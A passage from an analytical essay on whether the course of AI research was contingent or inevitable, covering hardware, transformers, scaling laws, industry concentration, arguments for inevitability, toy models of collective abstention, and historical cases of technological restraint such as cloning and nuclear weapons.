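The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are bad at this because they work through instructions in sequence and fetch their data through a single narrow channel. Engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but designed most of them for LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. Developing a new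 chip now costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, and without a mass market nobody could keep funding chips suited to neural networks.

Video games provided the mass market for graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU performs many simple calculations at once to draw a picture, and the same circuits are good at multiplying tables of numbers. Hooker compares two experiments in which a network learned to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

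The best-known success came in 2012. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes how the Toronto student Alex Krizhevsky trained a network called AlexNet on two NVIDIA graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. It learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had begun in 2006 against conventional wisdom. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. After that, neural networks went from appearing in almost none of the leading computer vision papers to almost all of them.

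Gamers bought graphics cards for reasons unrelated to AI, so in this respect the timing was an accident. Krizhevsky was probably replaceable, since a Swiss laboratory's GPU-trained network, DanNet, had won four smaller image contests in 2011. It's harder to say what would have happened without games. Around 2005 chipmakers were already turning to parallel designs because single processors were reaching their speed limits, so suitable hardware would probably have arrived anyway, but later and at greater cost.

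Hooker's argument can also support determinism. If hardware held neural networks back, then researchers' opinions mattered less than the cost of computing. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *The perceptron controversy*, claims that running neural networks twenty years earlier would have taken unaffordable amounts of silicon. That is plausible for a network as large as AlexNet, but not for the small experiments that Papert had in mind.

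Hooker thinks the hardware lottery continues. Capsule networks, for example, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. She concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### The transformer and OpenAI's bet on size

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The design suited GPUs from the start. Earlier networks for language mostly read a text one word at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words with one another, and a GPU can make many of those comparisons at once.

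Google could have kept the transformer secret, but someone else would probably have found something similar within a few years. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing, and quoted a researcher there who could not imagine it releasing the transformer papers now. But when the transformer paper came out, other groups had been publishing on attention since 2014, and a month earlier Facebook researchers had released a different design for translation that also didn't process text word by word.

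OpenAI then made much larger transformers than almost anyone thought sensible. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Google had more money and chips but was slower to commit to size. By April 2022 it had a language model three times as big as GPT-3, but it could already see what OpenAI had achieved.

### The Bitter Lesson and scaling laws

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made quick progress by building their own knowledge into their systems, but systems that relied on large-scale search or learning later outperformed them. If Sutton is right, researchers can take many routes for a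 decade or two, but cheap computing will push them towards the same kind of method.

Sutton's examples fit his argument less neatly than the essay suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions but also judged them using thousands of features that people had chosen. His argument also applies to any method that improves with more computing, not only neural networks.

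Scaling laws make the benefit of size measurable. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words). E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The paper's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

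DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for an estimated loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for an estimated loss of about 1.94. The two took roughly the same computing power to train, so DeepMind had been making its models too big and training them on too little data. Mechanize's founders later re-examined the estimates with a colleague and found errors, but their corrected version has the same form.

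Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar curves in 2017 for translation, speech and images. In their tests, a better design usually lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This supports convergence, because it suggests that many designs improve with size in much the same way. Predictable returns also make a large training run less risky, which encourages rival companies to do the same. But the formula only gives the loss for a given model size N and amount of data D, and somebody still has to decide to pay for them.

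Another argument for convergence is that different networks may learn similar things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) used captioned pictures to compare which items each network treated as most alike. Language models trained only on text agreed to some extent with vision models, and better language models agreed more. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the networks were also transformers trained on internet data, so they may resemble one another partly because people built them alike.

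### Rivals to the transformer at equal compute

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some alternative designs avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, which takes little computation to maintain but can lose details.

The fairest tests train rival designs on the same data with about the same computing power. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared models with 8 billion weights. A model built on Mamba, a running-summary design, matched the transformer on many tasks but was worse at copying from its input, such as looking up a number in a long telephone list. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on average across twelve standard tests.

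Later results point the same way. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, needed about 14 per cent less computing power than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss. In early 2026 the Allen Institute for AI reported that a hybrid with 7 billion weights matched its earlier transformer on a standard knowledge test after about half as much training text. But MiniMax, which used a hybrid in early 2025, went back to full attention later that year because the hybrid was weaker at complicated reasoning. Shen Nie and colleagues found in 2024 that models that generate text by gradually filling in blanks needed about 16 times as much computing power as conventional language models to reach the same loss.

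Moonshot's reduction in computing power is small compared with ordinary progress. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, Kimi Linear's advantage is worth less than two months of progress. If the transformer had lost to such a hybrid, language models would be cheaper to run on long texts but probably not very different in ability.

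These tests still favour the transformer, because engineers have spent years tuning it and the chips and software suit it. The rivals are also similar to the transformer and, like it, learn by backpropagation. Nobody has spent a comparable amount on a radically different approach, so the tests provide little evidence of how one would perform.

### Concentration in a few companies

The cost of such a test limits who could run one. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of leading AI conference papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 to 38 per cent. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson says academics are being priced out. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts a broader class of notable models, put industry's share at nearly 90 per cent for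 2024 and over 90 per cent for 2025. Companies also have influence beyond their own models. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) notes that research articles with company involvement receive about twice as many citations as others.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether the range of ideas in AI research was shrinking. They used software to sort AI papers from a large preprint repository into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread and how much the topics differed. Diversity had stagnated, even though the field was growing so fast that 60 per cent of the papers dated from after 2018. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

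The researchers saw a risk of lock-in, because a company that keeps working on an alternative method pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Their evidence is suggestive at most, since researchers also crowd into a method when it works, and the data end in August 2020, before ChatGPT. The study cannot show whether anyone will regret the choice, because that depends on how good the neglected methods would have been.

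AI research is concentrated in a few companies, so a handful of executives could redirect the field, which makes its course more contingent. But these executives compete for the same customers and investors, so they may all make the same choice.

### Why rival laboratories are so close together

The leading companies usually match one another's advances within months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

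A laboratory's decisions can matter even if another could replace it within a year, because the gap between laboratories measures how fast others can follow a leader, and following is much easier than leading. The laboratories read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and mostly use the same kinds of chips. They can also learn directly from a rival's product. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude, as training material. Even where nobody copies, a successful release shows competitors which approach is worth funding.

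A short gap is therefore good evidence that one company could not have stopped the others by dropping out in 2025, but poor evidence about what they would have done if nobody had tried making language models very large.

### Did GPT-4 arrive as soon as it could?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, cite GPT-4 as an example of a technology invented soon after it became possible. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue, without showing the calculation, that the computing power to train a model of that level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

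A rough calculation suggests that 2020 is a reasonable date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for about three months. The A100 came out in May 2020. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, 25,000 chips would have cost $250–375 million, or 4 to 6 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2021.

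But NVIDIA had been selling an earlier chip, the V100, since 2017. About 70,000 of those could have done the same work in three months. At $10,000 each, they would have cost $700 million, about a quarter of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for a year. That is a lot for a company to risk on an untested idea, but governments have spent more on less promising ones. When the computing power "became available" therefore depends on how much somebody was willing to pay.

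GPT-4 required better methods as well as hardware. If improved methods halve the necessary computing power every eight months, someone using the methods of 2020 would have needed about eight times as much as OpenAI did in 2022. This supports Mechanize's claim that GPT-4 came promptly, because the real opportunity to build it came after 2020, but it weakens the claim that physical constraints set the date, because researchers had to find the better methods. The supply of chips also depended on earlier choices. NVIDIA put special circuits for neural networks into the V100 because AlexNet and its successors had created customers for them.

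Backpropagation is a less convenient example for Mechanize. If Papert was right, the demonstration of 1986 came about twenty years after it was possible.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, claims that deliberate choices have brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades closer. His examples are Google's publication of the transformer, OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation, and its release of ChatGPT. He adds that experts' forecasts of the time until AGI have become ten times shorter since 2020. This change shows how much recent progress surprised experts, but it doesn't show what caused that progress.

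The claim that these three choices made a difference of decades is hard to justify. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so the release cannot have led to GPT-4, though it helped bring in money for later models. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, and Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. The billion dollars was a pledge, and OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations. Microsoft's billion came in 2019 as an investment. Without these three choices, progress might have been several years slower. A difference of decades would be easier to defend for the choices of the 1960s and 1970s, when few people worked on neural networks and nobody was close behind them.

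### Timing, architecture and eventual capability

The timing of AI was the least fixed part of its history. One company's decision probably shifted it by months or a few years, because others were working on similar things. Neglecting a whole approach may have delayed progress by a decade or more, although the cost of computing limited how much anyone could have gained by starting earlier.

Whether the architecture was inevitable depends on how precisely one describes it. Sutton's argument and the repeated invention of backpropagation make it likely that researchers would have ended up training large networks on parallel chips. The transformer itself was less certain, since hybrid architectures now perform about as well. Researchers chose its details, such as the number of layers, by taste and experiment.

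AI's eventual capability looks the most robust to changes in the course of research, at least up to the level of existing systems. Once a society had cheap parallel computing and a vast amount of digital text, several designs could have produced something about as capable as GPT-4, and several companies had reasons to try. The evidence is weaker for systems that nobody has built, because scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next word but not which new abilities it will have.

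## What is the case that advanced AI is inevitable?

The claim that advanced AI (AGI or anything beyond it) is inevitable requires a reason to think that someone will always be willing to pay for it. Some writers extrapolate from past trends, and others argue that if research never stops, it will eventually find everything worth finding. Most writers now point to competition between companies and countries.

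### Arguments from trends

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, which could then create still greater intelligence. He called the result the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. Largely because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

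Vinge had doubts about the hardware. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could mean the brain was ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years and the larger one about 50. Vinge thought that if the larger estimate was right, hardware might stop improving before it matched the brain, and the Singularity might never come.

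Vinge was more confident about what people would do. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government feared it. He argued that automation gives such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it ensures that someone else gets it first. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge had not made this argument when he first declared the Singularity inevitable in 1983.

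The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied more heavily on the trend itself. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that when one technology levels off, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so overall progress stays exponential. He called this the law of accelerating returns, traced it back to the Big Bang and put the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

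The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, replied that growth under competition always meets limits. Kurzweil might have mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first roughly double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, which few real measurements could distinguish. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen, 32,768 and 970.

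Assuming an S-curve is no safer than assuming exponential growth. Fisher and Severini report that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. They also describe a much older exponential forecast from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and predicted that the rate of technological progress would approach infinity by 2025.

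Even a trend that has held for a century shows only what happened while people kept paying for it. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend stayed steady because companies kept adding researchers, so we can't infer from it what would happen if governments or investors decided to stop.

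Effective accelerationists look to physics for a reason why progress will continue anyway. Their movement began online in 2022, and one of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". The founders claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, that intelligent civilisations are very good at this, and that resistance is futile. They appeal to a result in statistical physics, which in simplified form is

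P(process) / P(same process in reverse) = e^(Q/kT).

Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. A burning log releases so much heat that the ash and smoke will practically never turn back into a log. But the formula compares a process with its reversal, not with what could happen instead. A log in a dry shed can stay unburnt for centuries. A world without advanced AI would also obey the laws of thermodynamics.

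### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an argument that doesn't depend on any particular trend. His technological completion conjecture, which appears in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and *Superintelligence* (2014), is that if scientific and technological research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like flight, rather than a particular aeroplane. The conjecture therefore doesn't specify what form a technology will take or when it will arrive.

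Bostrom's reason was that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Reading the first human genome took an international project 13 years and roughly $3 billion, but a single laboratory can now read one in days for under $1,000. Similar progress could undermine a ban on AI. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, the power needed would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. A government that had banned only the largest training runs would have to police ever smaller ones. However, researchers make much of that progress by experimenting on large models, so an effective ban would probably slow it.

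Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. People might also continue research in general but never develop one particular technology. A permanent ban on AGI would be an exception of this second kind, so nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail.

Bostrom was also less certain about the future than Vinge. As Fisher and Severini explain, Bostrom thought it likely that technological trends would continue and that superintelligence was feasible, but he did not think anyone could guarantee either. He argued that people should still try to influence technology, because it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He therefore recommended differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative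 to dangerous ones so that, for example, a vaccine arrives before the virus.

### Competition between societies

Competition might explain why exceptions to Bostrom's conjecture would not last. Allan Dafoe, who tried in 2015 to rehabilitate technological determinism, called his version of this idea military–economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that adopt effective ones grow richer and win wars, and the rest must copy them or lose power, sometimes to a foreign ruler. In the long run, the surviving societies have the effective technologies, whether or not their members wanted them.

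Japan shows how copying can work. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with American steam warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within about twenty years a new Japanese government was building railways and a conscript army on Western models.

The mechanism works better when rivalry is more intense and the technology gives a larger advantage. Military selection has probably been weaker since 1945, because states now seldom conquer one another outright. Most countries also survive without making their own airliners or nuclear weapons.

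Competition also explains the spread of technologies better than their invention, because it rewards what already works. A country that spends heavily on an AI system that fails, or that its operators can't control, ends up worse off than one that waited. To explain why anyone would build the first AGI, a determinist has to add that leaders foresee an advantage and expect to keep it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values being first to AGI at 100, losing control of it at −1,000, and a world where nobody builds it at 0. If *r* is the chance of losing control, building first is worth

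100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*,

which is positive only if *r* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A government that put the risk at 20 per cent would prefer that nobody build AGI, though it might still join a race if it thought a rival had started one. The determinist's best answer is that governments and companies will disagree about *r*, and the one with the lowest estimate may go ahead.

### The Mechanize essay

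The most direct recent case for inevitability is the 2025 essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Barnett and colleagues argue, in order, that:

1. Every invention rests on earlier ones, which limits what people can build and when.
2. Nobody designed this sequence. Inventors often reach the same result independently, and isolated civilisations developed similar technologies.
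3. There is therefore often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. People can forgo a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. If it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, they can delay it but not forgo it.
5. AI offers such an advantage, because machines can in principle perform any task. A country that declines it will quickly fall far behind.
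6. In the long run, AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that assists them.

They conclude that full automation of the economy is inevitable and that their only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

The first three premises make it likely that several groups could build advanced AI, but not that any of them will. The fourth is meant to show that one of them will. As evidence, Barnett and colleagues mostly cite failures to contain technologies that already existed, such as British textile machinery and encryption software. Copying a working machine is usually much easier than building the first one, so these cases are weak evidence that nobody could stop the first one from being built. Nuclear weapons support their argument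 better, though the first bomb was a wartime project.

The fifth premise holds only if an AI's owner can control it. Vinge saw this difficulty and drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous versions. That is plausible if the danger is uncertain or falls mainly on other people, but competitors would have much less reason to want a machine that they expected to ruin its builder.

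### How long could everyone abstain?

AGI stays unbuilt only if everyone who could build it abstains, whereas a single builder is enough to end the abstention. A toy calculation shows how much this asymmetry matters. Suppose that *n* actors could each build AGI, that each has probability *p* of doing so in any given year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody has built it after *T* years is

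(1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If each of ten actors has a 1 per cent chance of building advanced AI in any year (*p* = 0.01), the chance that none of them builds it in 20 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With two actors, it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why determinists are unimpressed when one company or country promises restraint.

The assumption of independence matters as much as the number of actors. Suppose instead that all ten obey a treaty that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that all ten build if it does. Each actor still has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining each year, but now they all abstain or build together.

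| Ten actors, each with a 1 per cent chance of building per year | Chance that nobody builds in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 13% |
| Half of each actor's risk comes from a shared cause | 33% |
| All of each actor's risk comes from a shared cause | 82% |

A shared supply of chips could have a similar effect. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If companies at such a bottleneck refused to sell, they would block several aspiring AI developers at once, but only until one of them found another source or a method that needed fewer chips.

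Actors' decisions can also influence one another in ways that make building more likely. If ten actors suspect each other of cheating and each one's chance of building rises to 5 per cent a year, the chance that nobody builds in 20 years falls to about 1 in 29,000. The number of actors may also grow. If it starts at two and doubles every five years, with *p* back at 1 per cent and decisions independent, the chance that nobody builds in 20 years is about 22 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the number stays at two.

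The calculation supports determinism most strongly over long periods. If the yearly chance that someone builds advanced AI is fixed, however small, someone will almost certainly build it eventually. If ten independent actors each have a 1 per cent chance of building it each year, the chance that none of them has done so after a century is about 1 in 23,000.

But the chance need not stay fixed, because people can get better at coordinating. Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's inability to steer technology as permanent, yet international inspectors now visit nuclear plants, which nobody did in 1945. Suppose that two independent actors each start with a 1 per cent chance per year of building advanced AI, and that better monitoring and agreements halve this chance every ten years. The chance that neither ever builds it is then about 74 per cent. For ten actors, the chance that none ever does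 is about 22 per cent.

In this model, advanced AI is inevitable only if the yearly chance that someone builds it doesn't shrink fast enough. Cheaper computing and better methods raise that chance, while better coordination lowers it. Bostrom's conjecture is a reason to expect the cost of building to fall, but it doesn't show how well governments will coordinate.

### Exceptions and delays

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. After discussing nuclear power, they defend this only for technologies that offer a decisive advantage. Drago thinks this narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people did not develop must not have been decisive.

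He is right that the claim narrows, but a narrower claim could still cover AI. It is also testable if people judge a technology's advantages before checking whether anyone built it. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing this for human cloning, which they admit looks like a counterexample. They say cloning would take many decades to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. That is plausible whether or not one accepts determinism, because a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other child.

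Their allowance for delay is harder to defend. If a delay can be of any length, no amount of restraint could count as evidence against their claim, because even a ban that had lasted a century might fail next year. They could set a limit, such as 30 years, but the claim would then be much easier to refute. Allowing unlimited delay also concedes a lot, because a delay of 50 years would make an enormous difference to people alive today.

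### Small events and social reactions

One person's decision can affect almost everything that follows. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. Anyone who claims that history will turn out roughly the same regardless has to explain why events like this don't send it in very different directions.

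A determinist can reply that most small events make no lasting difference, though a few do. Petrov's decision may have been one of the few, if it determined whether industrial society, and every technology that depends on it, would survive. It is weaker evidence about which technologies a surviving society would build.

Large numbers of people can also change course in response to a technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two scenarios, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI gradually erodes institutions or human influence until people lose control. He points out that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. They largely leave out workers who organise, voters who demand laws, and users who resent a machine that limits their freedom. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won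 rules on how studios may use AI.

Jedlička expects such reactions to start before the technology is complete. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that is caused by the expectation of advanced AI and is powerful enough to redirect AI's development. If enough people believe the technological Singularity is close, they may prevent it.

He makes a good case that a smooth, unopposed transition is unlikely, but this doesn't show that opposition would succeed. He accepts that the direct impact of machine-breakers such as the Luddites was often short-lived, and he doesn't specify when a backlash would be strong enough to matter. Most of his mechanisms concern how AI spreads and what it does to society, not whether anyone builds it. He also stresses that America, Europe and China have very different institutions, which makes any uniform outcome less likely, including one in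 which all three stop building AI.

A moderate determinist can accept most of these objections. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, the blogger Keller argues that how people produce things strongly shapes their society. Farming with ploughs rewards physical strength more than farming with hoes does, and plough societies became more patriarchal. But Keller notes that some water stays in mountain lakes instead of reaching the sea, and some ice has remained frozen for over a million years. A society can likewise resist its incentives for a long time, as the Amish have done.

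Keller also thinks that societies can reach the same outcome in very different ways. On this account, Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to keep governing so much territory. But Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died when India became independent. If AI is similar, people could have a great deal of influence over how it goes even if they can't prevent it.

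This version of determinism is much easier to defend than the claim that choices make no difference. It allows that the timing is uncertain and that choices can change some of the effects, but holds that a strong and lasting incentive will probably prevail in the end. The Amish are not a counterexample, because they live under the protection of a country that adopted the technologies they declined.

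### Would inevitability excuse those who hasten AI?

Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse killing someone today. An inevitable event can come sooner or later, and in better or worse ways, and people are responsible for the difference they make.

Besides arguing that full automation is inevitable, Barnett and colleagues argue that it would be good, because it would bring medical cures and great abundance, and that people should therefore accelerate it. If they are right about the benefits and the risks are small enough, this argument could justify their work. But it assumes that they can change when automation arrives. If they deserve credit for earlier cures, they also share responsibility for any harm caused by giving society less time to prepare.

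One of them, Matthew Barnett, has himself described a possible harm. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, he guessed that there was a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett does not expect this to leave most people destitute, because he thinks they could live on welfare, investments and gifts. He may be right, but that depends on political decisions that people might make better with more time.

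Delay also does harm. Keller worries about children who will die because a life-saving technology came too late, and doesn't want the United States to stop AI progress unilaterally. But Keller objects that Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay on inevitability and hardly argue for the benefits. Keller writes that people who speed up AI should defend that choice and "should not pretend that we are innocent agents of gravity".

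A company may reply that if it stopped, a competitor would soon take its place. This reduces the company's responsibility for the eventual outcome but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose its withdrawal would delay AGI by a month. About five million people die worldwide each month, so the company's choice matters a great deal if AGI would bring cures that save many of them, or if it would cause a disaster that a month of safety work could prevent.

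It can also matter who does the work. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Someone who counts only consequences would probably tell George to accept, but Williams objected that this gives too little weight to George's own commitments. Even without that objection, the example excuses only people who would do the work more slowly or more carefully than their replacement, not someone who takes the job to speed it up.

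Drago likewise thinks that people remain morally responsible whatever their incentives, and compares blaming incentives to saying that one was only following orders. People have an excuse when they could not have acted otherwise. But the arguments for inevitability are about humanity as a whole, and even if somebody is bound to build AGI, no particular engineer has to help.

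## Have societies ever held back a technology that was within reach?

Since 1996, biologists have known how to clone a mammal from an adult's cell, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. If competition made every feasible technology inevitable, cases like this would be rare. Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint lasts only when a technology's advantage is small or slow to arrive, or when a substitute works about as well.

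One can test this reply by asking, for each case, how large an advantage people gave up, whether they had a substitute, who enforced the restraint, and how long it lasted. Restraint can mean delay (building a technology later than possible), redirection (pursuing another way to meet the same need), or abandonment (stopping with no plan to resume).

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. It collects only cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes machines that people dropped merely because the machines would have been unprofitable.

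### Cloning and recombinant DNA

Scientists in Scotland made Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult ewe's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They made 277 such eggs and got one lamb. After they announced her birth in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide ban, but its declaration isn't binding, and the United States still has no federal ban. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys in a similar way, so cloning a person is probably feasible, though very risky for the child.

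Societies have refrained from cloning humans for almost thirty years without a world authority to enforce the restraint. But few people would gain much from cloning, and most couples who can't conceive can use in vitro fertilisation or a donor. Cloning therefore fits the determinist reply well.

Scientists gave up more, but for a shorter time, when they paused some work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses into them. Berg's group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

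As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded, and later relaxed them when no harm appeared. By 1982, American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by altered bacteria.

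The method offered a large advantage and had no substitute, but the moratorium on it lasted only about seven months, a delay that determinists can accept. It probably held because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and everybody expected to start again soon.

AI Impacts also found that scientists have particular influence over a technology while it is young. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, including one on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The estimated benefit is $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists mostly avoided the subject until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Opposition from scientists and activists has still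 prevented much of the research that would show whether the method is safe. But the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so it is hard to say how much any one government has given up.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. American officials doubted that germs would be reliable on a battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspectors.

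The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the programme had existed.

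A substitute makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it, since both superpowers had the same one and only the United States stopped. The Soviet programme also shows that an unverified promise may do little to restrain a country, although there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained militarily from breaking its promise.

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but sixty years later only nine have them.

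Allies of the United States often had a substitute for nuclear weapons in its promise to defend them. The United States also pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to end their weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added international inspections. The determinist reply is less convincing for Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and gave up its programme in the 1960s, though its leaders may have counted on American help in a war. South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, as the fighting on its borders ended and its government prepared to give up power.

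These decisions are good evidence that a country can decline a powerful weapon and survive, but weak evidence that the whole world can, because other countries kept theirs. The nuclear powers have also declined particular kinds of weapon. Maas mentions radiological "death dust" and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A determinist can fairly answer that a country with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs would gain little from Teller's bomb.

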